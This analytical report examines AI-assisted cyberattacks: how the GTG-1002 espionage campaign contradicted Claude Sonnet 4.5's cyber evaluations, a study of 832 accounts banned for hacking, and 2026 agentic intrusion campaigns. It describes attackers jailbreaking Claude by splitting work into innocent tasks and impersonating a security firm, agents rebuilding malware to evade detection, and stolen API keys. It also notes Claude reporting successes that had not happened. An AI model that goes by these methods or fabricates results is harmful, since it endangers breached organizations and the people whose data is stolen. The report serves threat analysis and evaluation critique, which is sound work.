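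In November 2025, Anthropic called these false results an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. That judgment was soon outdated. *BlueSTAR* cites a breach, disclosed by the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, that a system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. Those agents were models undergoing evaluation, so the case shows that agents could complete an intrusion, but not that a criminal or state group had used them to do so.

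## What the espionage campaign contradicted and what critics disputed

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, about two weeks after detecting the espionage campaign. It wrote in the model's system card that feedback from red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) suggested the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". In November, the company reported that GTG-1002 had used Claude to carry out intrusions "largely autonomously".

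Anthropic did not name the model in its November report, but the group almost certainly used one older than Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic was already banning the group's accounts before Sonnet 4.5 was released. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its predecessors on almost every cyber test, so a model that was probably weaker had done something that testers thought Sonnet 4.5 could not do.

### What the system card concluded

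The red teamers' judgment appears at the end of the card's main section on cyber abilities. In a later section, on tests for the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made the narrower claim that Sonnet 4.5 could not yet "substantially scale cyber-enabled catastrophic events". The campaign does not contradict that claim. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* put the number of organizations breached at four, and Anthropic did not describe any of the break-ins as a catastrophe. The campaign was also not technically advanced, so whether it contradicts the red teamers' judgment depends on what "mostly-autonomous" means.

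Readers in September could easily have missed the difference between the two claims. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* quoted a third passage from the card, in which Anthropic described "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. The passage sounds like reassurance about ordinary espionage as well as catastrophes.

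Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took about ten days, so it was probably finished or nearly finished when the card came out. Some employees therefore knew about the campaign, but the card does not mention it. The investigators may not have told the card's writers, or the writers may have known and decided that a campaign with human approvals was not mostly autonomous.

The card's threat models included state hackers. Anthropic tracked three cyber dangers: more high-consequence attacks by groups with few resources, a dramatic increase in smaller attacks such as ransomware, and more or worse attacks by the most sophisticated groups, including states. It added that a model might help the sophisticated groups while generating only "a smaller proportion of an attack". The problem was how Anthropic tested for this danger and what it inferred from the results.

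### Hard puzzles and easy targets

Anthropic and the security company Irregular developed 23 private challenges to represent the three dangers. They were meant to be much harder than public ones, and Sonnet 4.5 solved almost none at the highest difficulty level. Anthropic's reassurance depended on these failures, because the model could already solve more than 80% of the public Cybench hacking challenges when it had 30 attempts at each.

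GTG-1002 did not need exceptional skill. Its agents used freely available tools to look for known kinds of flaws, and many organizations are vulnerable to that. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, complained that most organizations cannot even stop staff from choosing bad passwords, and that attackers still wreck them with simple scripts. He was arguing against excitement about AI, but his point also gives reason to doubt that a model is safe because it fails expert-level puzzles.

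Anthropic also tested the models on mock networks, which it considered its most realistic test. Each model had five attempts per network, and an attempt succeeded if the model reached at least one critical asset. Sonnet 4.5 got into a network of 30 machines running web software with a known vulnerability, where every earlier Claude model had failed. But no model reached a critical asset in any of five other networks, and Anthropic based its finding of a "critical gap" on these failures.

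A spy can tolerate a much higher failure rate than this test suggests. If VentureBeat's count is right, GTG-1002 got into four organizations despite failing against 26 of its 30 targets, or 87%. An attacker can abandon a well-defended network and try another, but Anthropic's testers counted the difficult networks as evidence of the model's limits. That is reasonable for judging whether a model could break into a particular power grid, but less useful for judging whether it could break into at least one of 30 targets.

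### The missing scaffold

In May, Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 on such networks with the Incalmo harness. It dropped the harness for Sonnet 4.5, saying the models had improved, and gave the model an ordinary command line on a machine with standard security tools. Testing without a harness shows how much a model can do alone, but it is a poor way to find the most an attacker could do with it.

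GTG-1002 put its greatest effort into the part that the testers removed. To see why this matters, suppose an intrusion has ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. With one attempt per step, it completes the intrusion about 11% of the time. If the software or a person catches each failure and lets the agent try each step up to three times, the same model completes the intrusion about 92% of the time.

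The example assumes that each attempt is independent and that someone notices every failure. Real operations don't fully meet these assumptions, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. But even the agent with an 11% success rate would get into about three of 30 similar targets.

Anthropic acknowledged this limitation in general terms in the card, writing that better scaffolding, looser limits on how much text a model could process, and repeated attempts might together amount to "a sizable overhang", meaning ability that its tests had not brought out. This is hard to reconcile with the confidence it placed in the five failed network tests. Rerunning them with a framework like GTG-1002's would show how much the scaffold contributed, but neither document includes such a test.

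The human approvals also explain some of the conflict. In the mock networks, the model had to get from its instructions to the critical asset by itself, while in the campaign an operator reviewed the findings and approved the next phase. A system could fail in the mock networks and still succeed in the campaign, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it "largely autonomous". Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the need for an operator was why the company had not called the attack fully automatic. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), from the House Committee on Homeland Security, describes the same operation as "partially autonomous".

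These explanations complement each other, but the missing scaffold matters most for threat modeling because a developer cannot know in advance what framework a well-funded attacker will build. The developer can define "autonomous" and readily add easier targets to its tests.

### Tests of whether Claude would refuse

The card separately reports whether the model would agree to help an attacker. Anthropic gave its models 150 malicious coding requests, with no safeguards beyond the models' own training. Sonnet 4.5 handled 98.7% of them safely, compared with 89.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

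GTG-1002's requests were harder to classify. Anthropic reported that the hackers broke their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm. In another of the card's tests, Anthropic gave the models files containing malicious code along with requests that had a defensive purpose, such as finding vulnerabilities, and counted helping as correct. Without extra instructions, Sonnet 4.5 helped 87% of the time and Sonnet 4 helped 54%.

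Anthropic had good reason to want this improvement, since defenders are paying customers with a legitimate need, but it also helps attackers who successfully impersonate defenders. The published tests used individual requests and files, whereas GTG-1002 spread its work across many accounts, so no single conversation contained the whole attack.

### What the skeptics objected to

Security researchers began criticizing the November report within a day. Their most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other organizations could use to check whether the same attackers had targeted them. According to CyberScoop, British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off the shelf, that detections for them already existed, and that defenders could do nothing with the report.

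An offensive security specialist who uses the name djnn was harsher, writing in a post that The Stack quoted that the report "smells like bullshit." djnn listed what was missing, including the tools the hackers used, the kind of information they stole and any way to recognize an AI agent in a network. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have handled.

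Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, since some defenders did receive indicators. It doesn't help outsiders judge whether the account is true, because the recipients have not published the indicators either.

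The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report from the security company Volexity that included indicators of compromise. Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group with suspected links to China was using language models, citing the campaign's pace, its variety and some nonsensical decisions. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from the attack, which it could document publicly. Anthropic could observe the AI being used but published almost no evidence of the attack itself. A convincing public case would need evidence of both the attack and the AI's use in the same operation.

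Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the bug and the fix.

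Anthropic did stand to gain from its November report, which urged security teams to adopt AI, because it sells AI to them. Anthropic's Logan Graham then cited the campaign before the House Committee on Homeland Security while arguing for limits on chip exports to China and for government testing of models. But none of his recommendations singled out open models, and LeCun's employer, which released such models, had its own interest in avoiding rules for them. The report also embarrassed Anthropic, which had to admit that foreign spies had deceived its product for days before the company noticed. Anthropic's interests are a reason to discount its adjectives and unsupported estimates, but a weaker reason to think it invented the campaign.

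### Why a Chinese group would use Claude

The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state group to build a private system, since companies like Anthropic watch for misuse. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted Anthropic to catch them, to show Washington what they could do.

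Graham's simpler explanation was that the attackers chose Claude for its coding and agentic abilities. He also said they routed their activity through a hidden network to avoid being noticed, which people who wanted publicity would have had little reason to do. Saade's theory could still be right if they meant to be caught eventually, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't support it.

### What Congress and MITRE added

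Congress examined the campaign but did not independently confirm it. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, it took the facts in its letter from the company's report. At the December hearing, Graham repeated the main claims under oath. Another witness, the security investor Michael Coates, called the use of AI to orchestrate the attack a critical development, but he also relied on Anthropic's publication. Neither the letter nor Graham's written statement names a victim or cites a government agency's findings.

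MITRE added the campaign to its catalog of attack techniques. The entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, cites the same source for every one, and contains no indicators, victims or new evidence, so it does not corroborate the campaign. Its main benefit is a common vocabulary that lets a company look up each technique and check whether its defenses would detect it. This supplies one of the items djnn had found missing.

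MITRE's entry goes further than Anthropic's account in places. It classes the hackers' testing servers as compromised infrastructure, meaning machines that attackers have taken over from someone else, while Anthropic described them only as dedicated systems for penetration testing. MITRE also writes that data left the victims' networks "over Claude", which Anthropic did not say. A reader who treats the entry as a second source could mistake these interpretations for findings.

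### What the 80% to 90% figure measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but the company was inconsistent about what that work included. In the full report, the figure covers "tactical operations" or "tactical work", with people contributing 10% to 20% of "total effort". In the public summary, it covers the campaign. Graham spoke of work that used to require humans, and his written statement refers to tasks. The tactical work excludes choosing the targets and building the framework, so 90% of it could be a much smaller share of the whole campaign.

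The company based its estimate on the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. Its two timed examples allow a partial check. Exploiting a vulnerability took 1 to 4 hours of agent work and 2 to 10 minutes of review. Extracting data took 2 to 6 hours of agent work and 5 to 20 minutes of review.

| Claude's share of | Using a weakness | Taking data |
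|---|---|---|
| Time, over all combinations of the figures | 86% to 99% | 86% to 99% |
| Time, if shorter runs got shorter reviews | 96% to 97% | 95% to 96% |
| Actions listed by Anthropic | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Final approvals | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

People therefore account for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, and probably about 3% to 5%. That is mostly below Anthropic's estimate of 10% to 20%. The company may have included human work that the examples leave out, such as correcting false results. It may also have counted tasks rather than time, which is how Graham described the figure. By number of actions, the AI's share in the examples is 82% and 88%, which leaves people with 18% and 12%, both within Anthropic's range.

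Claude's share of the actions depends on how finely someone divides the work. Anthropic lists scanning a network, cataloging its services and mapping its weak points as three separate actions. It also groups the 14 actions in the first example under five headings. If each heading counts as one task, Claude has five tasks and the operator has two, so Claude's share falls to 71% for the same work.

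Counting decisions is harder still. Claude made many small choices about what to scan or which password to try, and most mattered little individually. In the first example, the operator made one choice, whether to attack, and the break-in depended on it. By that standard, a person made the most important decision after perhaps five minutes of work. But in the second example, the agents created a hidden account without separate approval, so the operator did not make every consequential decision.

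None of these measures includes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part. Suppose, for illustration, that two programmers spent four weeks on it, or 320 hours, and that the agents then worked for ten hours on each of the 30 targets, or 300 hours. People would have done more than half of the work. If the group reused the framework against another 300 targets, the human share would fall to under a tenth, not counting reviews. A single campaign may therefore be the wrong unit for measuring the human share, because the group did most of the human work once and could reuse it in later attacks.

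Even an accurate percentage would not show how much AI added. Someone who runs an ordinary vulnerability scanner for four hours and reads the results for ten minutes has automated 96% of the total time without a language model. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as advanced automation under human supervision and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

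Her objection is stronger for scanning and testing passwords, which hackers automated long ago, than for reading an unfamiliar database and deciding which records would interest an intelligence service. A script can search for chosen words, but someone has to know what to search for. Anthropic could have answered her and Easterly by estimating how long each task would have taken with conventional tools. It offered only an estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team. That may not be separate evidence, because an operator can get through ten times as much work if Claude does 90% of each job.

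### What holds if the skeptics are right

Live Science concluded that the campaign's significance did not depend on whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work, but the percentage matters for judging the campaign's scale. If the model's work takes none of the operator's time, automating 50% of a job lets one person do twice as much, automating 80% five times as much, and automating 90% ten times as much. Any of these gains would be useful to a spy agency, but Anthropic's claims about scale depend heavily on a number that nobody outside the company can verify.

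The campaign's challenge to cyber testing is better supported. Developers had treated failure on hard puzzles and mock networks as good evidence that a model could not take part in serious operations. Claude contradicted this if it carried out substantial parts of a real break-in, whether or not it did 90% of the work. Several of the skeptics accept that it did carry out substantial parts. Mitrokotsa described an AI that mapped networks, produced attack code and collected passwords while people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but considered the orchestration new. If the attacks were trivial, the case against relying on expert-level tests is stronger.

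The campaign also contradicts the assumption that elite hackers gain from AI mainly through new exploits. GTG-1002 used known techniques, yet it thought a framework for running them through Claude was worth building. This is indirect evidence, because a group can waste money on a disappointing tool, and nobody knows whether it would have breached the same four organizations without the framework. If the attribution is wrong and the hackers were skilled criminals, the campaign would be weak evidence of what states gain from AI, though the lesson about testing would be unchanged.

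The espionage campaign would contradict the system card much less if Anthropic were wrong that any break-ins succeeded, because thirty failed attempts would be close to what the card led readers to expect.

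## What 832 banned accounts showed, March 2025 to March 2026

The data-extortion spree and the espionage campaign drew attention because they were unusual. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse". The company's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 is a better guide to ordinary misuse. Most account holders used Claude to prepare attacks, mainly by writing malware. Few used it to move through a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did.

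### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers accounts that Anthropic's automated systems or investigators had caught and that had enough detail to analyze. The researchers summarized what each user had done and matched the actions in the summaries to MITRE's catalog of attack techniques. The catalog groups these techniques by 14 tactics, or attacker aims, such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

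The 832 accounts are not a random sample. Anthropic also banned other accounts for hacking but did not say how many. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million bans for all reasons in the second half of 2025. The selection rule probably favored busy accounts, because someone who asks for one script and leaves gives analysts little to study. That would raise the number of techniques per account.

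One person or group may also use several accounts. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts, yet the study gives it a single profile, so the team must have combined some records. The team did not explain whether it did the same for other groups. If it didn't, a gang that split its work among five accounts would look like five attackers with narrow interests.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

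| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, how skilled they seem, links to known groups, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user had a chat window, a coding agent or direct access for their own software |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

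Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators supplied the impact scores.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Suppose a clearly malicious user makes working malware and gets 25 points for threat and 25 for vulnerability, but zero for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives zero, while adding gives 50. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice this user before the malware did any damage, as well as a beginner with no bad intent who makes something dangerous by accident. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the score measures how much a case should concern defenders and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

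### Mostly preparation

The most common uses were writing attack software and making it harder to detect:

| What users had Claude help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84% |
| Developing capabilities, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 55% |
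| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The late stages of an attack were also rare when the team counted observations instead of accounts. Moving through a network, gaining higher privileges, sending data out and causing damage together made up 8.7% of the 13,873 observations.

These results support the developers' earlier assumption that attackers mainly use models for familiar work. They also show that giving attackers an agent doesn't by itself change how they work. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, the tool attackers ran inside victims' networks in both famous campaigns, but most of these users seem to have used it as programmers do, to write software.

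The coding separates preparation from attack less clearly than the percentages suggest, because a user who asks for a program that steals files and a user whose agent is stealing files can both be labeled as collecting data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents that used an earlier version of the same data, confirms that the records mix the two. Some of the users behind the 54 accounts may therefore have only wanted code that could spread through a network, and many of the 56% who sought help with collecting data may never have entered anyone's computer.

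The 54 accounts matter to a developer even though they are few, because a single group that can attack 30 organizations may do more harm than hundreds of people writing malware that they never use.

### Skill and number of techniques

Guru and colleagues found that neither an attacker's skill nor the number of techniques they used was a good predictor of their account's risk score, although security analysts often judge attackers by both. Because the score includes points for skill, the researchers removed those points before comparing it with skill. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, which means that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27.

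The median account used 16 techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues wrote that five years ago such a range might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation. That may overstate the change, since one piece of malware can disguise itself, turn off security software, collect passwords and send them out. A beginner who asks for such a program can be counted as using many techniques in an afternoon, and could have bought a similar program before language models existed.

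The weak correlation with skill has other possible causes. Claude had to infer skill from chat logs, which are as poor a guide here as they were for the North Korean workers. Errors in those estimates would weaken the correlation even if the underlying relationship were strong. The sample also leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid detection.

Even so, the result is a problem for the several developers who define their thresholds by the attacker's skill. Anthropic's scenarios for Claude Opus 4, for example, separated low-level groups from elite ones. If low-skill and high-skill users get similar scores once they have a capable model, a developer cannot use skill to decide which accounts deserve attention. Skill may still affect whether an attack succeeds, which the score doesn't measure.

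What users did with Claude was a better guide to risk. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a network averaged 56.4 points out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as strong a marker of a high score. The difference is still only about ten points, and it may be partly built into the score, since Guru and colleagues say this kind of activity carries some of the highest risk weights.

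### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

GTG-1002 got the maximum score. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group differed in how it chained its techniques together.

A user might have Claude write a network scanner on Monday and a password stealer on Tuesday, then run both by hand. In GTG-1002's system, the agents chained the steps themselves, using the results of one to carry out the next. A list of techniques could look much the same in both cases, because MITRE's catalog had no entry for an agent that decides what to do next.

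This explanation is plausible, but the score of 100 is weak evidence for it. None of the score's three published parts gives points specifically for chaining. A state-backed group with clear intent, a coding agent and real victims would score highly even if a person typed every command. Anthropic also designed the score after investigating GTG-1002, so the top mark mainly confirms that the score matches what the investigators already thought. Their description of how the operation worked is better evidence, but it comes from one case.

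### The rise in risk scores

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

Almost all of the increase must have been from low to medium. Verizon's version of the data covers 793 attackers over eleven of the twelve months, and fewer than 1% of them (at most seven) were in the high or critical categories.

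The attackers' behavior changed much less than their scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common ones stayed about the same. Account discovery, in which an intruder learns which user accounts exist on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit the claim that attackers were using Claude deeper inside networks, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of medium-risk accounts.

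The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% may be partly due to where the boundary between low and medium lies. Roughly 45% of the accounts were above it over the whole year, so it was close to the middle of the distribution, where a small shift in scores can move many accounts across. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average increase of about six points would be enough to produce the whole rise.

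The score could have risen six points without any change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's classifiers became more sensitive, the same request could have received more points for impact. Newer models could also have raised the score, because the vulnerability part covers how much harm the model can enable. Rescoring both halves with the same classifiers would help separate these causes, but Guru and colleagues do not mention doing this.

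Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Only the first part of that period falls within the study, and most of the bans may have had nothing to do with hacking. But when enforcement changes this quickly, the mix of attackers caught will probably differ from one half-year to the next.

### What other data shows

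Verizon tested whether attackers were using Claude for anything unusual by counting how many programs in MITRE's catalog of known malicious programs and their techniques already used each technique that attackers had sought help with. The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. However, the test could not identify an entirely new technique because it used only techniques in MITRE's catalog.

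Verizon also compared what attackers asked Claude for with how real break-ins began. Its main dataset covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but it was the way in for only 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggested that AI might not be making phishing more successful against organizations. That may be true, but phishing's share would also have stayed the same if AI had made every way in equally more effective.

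Attackers' use of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, rose to 31% of breaches. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) gives the previous year's figure as 20% and treats the increase as support for Anthropic's findings. But the increase could also be explained without AI. In Verizon's data, the typical organization had 50% more critical vulnerabilities to fix than a year earlier, and the share that organizations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

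Heavy use of evasion is also common outside AI-assisted attacks. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), which maps ordinary threat reports to the same catalog, also has more entries for stealth than for any other tactic. But encrypting victims' files and sending stolen data out are among its five most common techniques, whereas doing damage and sending data out were rare in Anthropic's sample. The difference fits the idea that people use Claude mostly before an attack, but it may also reflect the sources, since threat reports usually describe attacks that have already happened.

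Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reached a similar conclusion in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It found that attackers were using AI for productivity, especially in early stages such as reconnaissance and malware development, but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster.

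The sources disagree most about unskilled attackers. Guru and colleagues reported that more low- and mid-skill users were applying Claude to live operations. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, found little sign that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. Those who benefited were mostly skilled already and used AI for ordinary programming, much as they had once used cheat sheets and copied code. Beginners got little from AI compared with ready-made scripts. AI had a larger effect on activities that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results.

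The two studies looked at different people. Anthropic's sample includes only those who used Claude enough to get caught, so it can't show how many beginners tried AI and gave up. Hughes and colleagues could see some of those beginners, but they did not study state groups or serious organized crime, and criminals may not post about methods that work. Their finding is still a reason to be cautious in interpreting the 16 techniques of the least skilled users in Anthropic's sample. If ready-made scripts can do the same things, Claude may have saved these users a download rather than years of training.

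Anthropic's figures also cover only one provider. Mishcon de Reya thinks they probably understate what the most capable attackers do, since such attackers can avoid Claude, although GTG-1002 did not. Attackers may also switch models partway through an operation, as OpenAI has noted, so someone who seems to Anthropic to be only preparing an attack could be doing the later work elsewhere. A search for attackers' accounts could miss cases like one Mandiant investigated, in which malware used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to look for login tokens.

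The sample ends in March 2026, and attackers have changed their methods since. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. The proportion of attackers who use AI inside victims' networks may already be well above 6.5%.

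## The campaigns of December 2025 to August 2026

The hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report cover operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most involve attackers who used Claude to move through a victim's network, which few of the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied had done. In most cases, Claude either carried out parts of the attack itself or coordinated other agents. These are the company's most notable cases, so they show what some attackers could do by mid-2026 but not how common such attacks were.

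The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. It did not name the versions the attackers used, so outsiders cannot compare these cases with the published tests of a particular model.

### Four operations

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Scale | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
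| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment | Data from thousands of organizations, most of them customers of breached software companies | Set general goals and turned the data into money |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | Chose the targets and assigned tasks to agents |
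| GTG-20006 | Russian state espionage | More than 20 organizations targeted | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated workflows |
| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations targeted | Built the workflows and took part in break-ins |

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used different tools but had the same aims. One of them used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for access keys that programmers had left inside. That affiliate broke into most of their confirmed victims' systems with these keys and others collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. Inside a network, the affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving certain data, and let it study the systems and write and run scripts until it finished. Anthropic thought the affiliates often did not understand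 the networks they were stealing from.

Many of the victims were customers of software companies that store other businesses' data. One affiliate broke into such a company, stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, an attacker used Claude to help steal data from thousands of customers of a software company.

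Criminals could rob many companies through one supplier without AI, as Connor Moucka's group apparently did in 2024. The agents may have helped more with speed. One affiliate went from a stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic gave no comparable time for a skilled intruder working without a model, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from several AI models. They extracted about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. The hacktivist then built a dark web search engine where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. It combined the newly stolen data with tens of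 millions of rows from other sources, including national health identifiers.

OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and the exposure of 140,000 people's political opinions may involve none of these. Developers had considered the hacking but had no threshold for a mass loss of privacy, so a framework could cover the break-in but not most of the harm it caused.

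Anthropic linked the Russian operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its main targets were Ukrainian officials and the companies that supply military drones. The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It also took over the Wi-Fi systems of at least three companies that serve hotels, to send malware to guests. Anthropic said Microsoft had reported on this method in July 2026. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

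This group's agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until no product detected it. If security products took 30 days to detect each version and programmers then took two weeks to build an undetected replacement, the group would have working malware 68% of the time. If agents could build the replacement in one day, that would rise to 97%.

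Anthropic wrote that attackers could now, "at least in theory", evade traditional detection faster than defenders update it. The company did not report how long a rebuild took or how often it worked. The method helps mainly against products that recognize known code. Defenders can still notice an unusual login or the bulk copying of a mailbox, whatever the malware looks like. But the case supports the 2025 warning by Rodriguez and colleagues that developers' tests neglected evasion.

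The Chinese-speaking group probably worked from Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic described two undergraduates as members of a larger group, although The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attributed the operation to those two. Both studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

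In this group's system, a lead agent divided the work among many subagents, and the software saved targets, passwords and instructions between sessions, much as GTG-1002's framework had. Thirteen other agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule, without supervision. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

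Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not say that a government directed it. The documents matched a state's interests, but the operators did all their hands-on work on victims inside China. Those are unusual targets for Chinese spies, and Anthropic did not explain the choice.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002's hardest task in 2025 was building the framework that coordinated its agents. By 2026, attackers could skip much of that work because, Anthropic found, free programs such as PentAGI reproduced much of the framework. Security testers use these programs legitimately, but several of the groups in the September report ran them or adapted versions of them. Anthropic also found that its 2025 description of GTG-1002's method now fitted every class of attacker it investigated.

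Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the same change in May 2026, when it described a suspected Chinese group that had used two such programs, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the programs worked with a memory system that tracked the target's weak points, so the agent could choose its next tool based on what it had already found.

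SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* covers a case from Google's September report in which a criminal built a framework from only an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. After breaking into a company's cloud systems, the criminal used it to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The framework's agents solved technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator.

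By November, the FBI was warning about ARTEX, one of the free programs. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google's analysts thought these frameworks still "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces that make them easier to catch.

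Many attackers therefore no longer need a skilled team to build a scaffold, so there is less reason to expect GTG-1002's method to spread slowly. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for months may still have to build a better scaffold.

### Stolen access to AI

A business that builds Claude into its own products connects to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and determines who pays. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer. Anthropic found that thieves can sell the key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and make their activity look like the owner's.

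The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A custom program searched public software packages for keys their owners had exposed by mistake. It tested them and rotated among those that worked, which mixed the hacktivist's requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. The ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from companies they broke into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. All the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic found no breach of its own systems by these groups.

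Other criminals specialized in obtaining AI access. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

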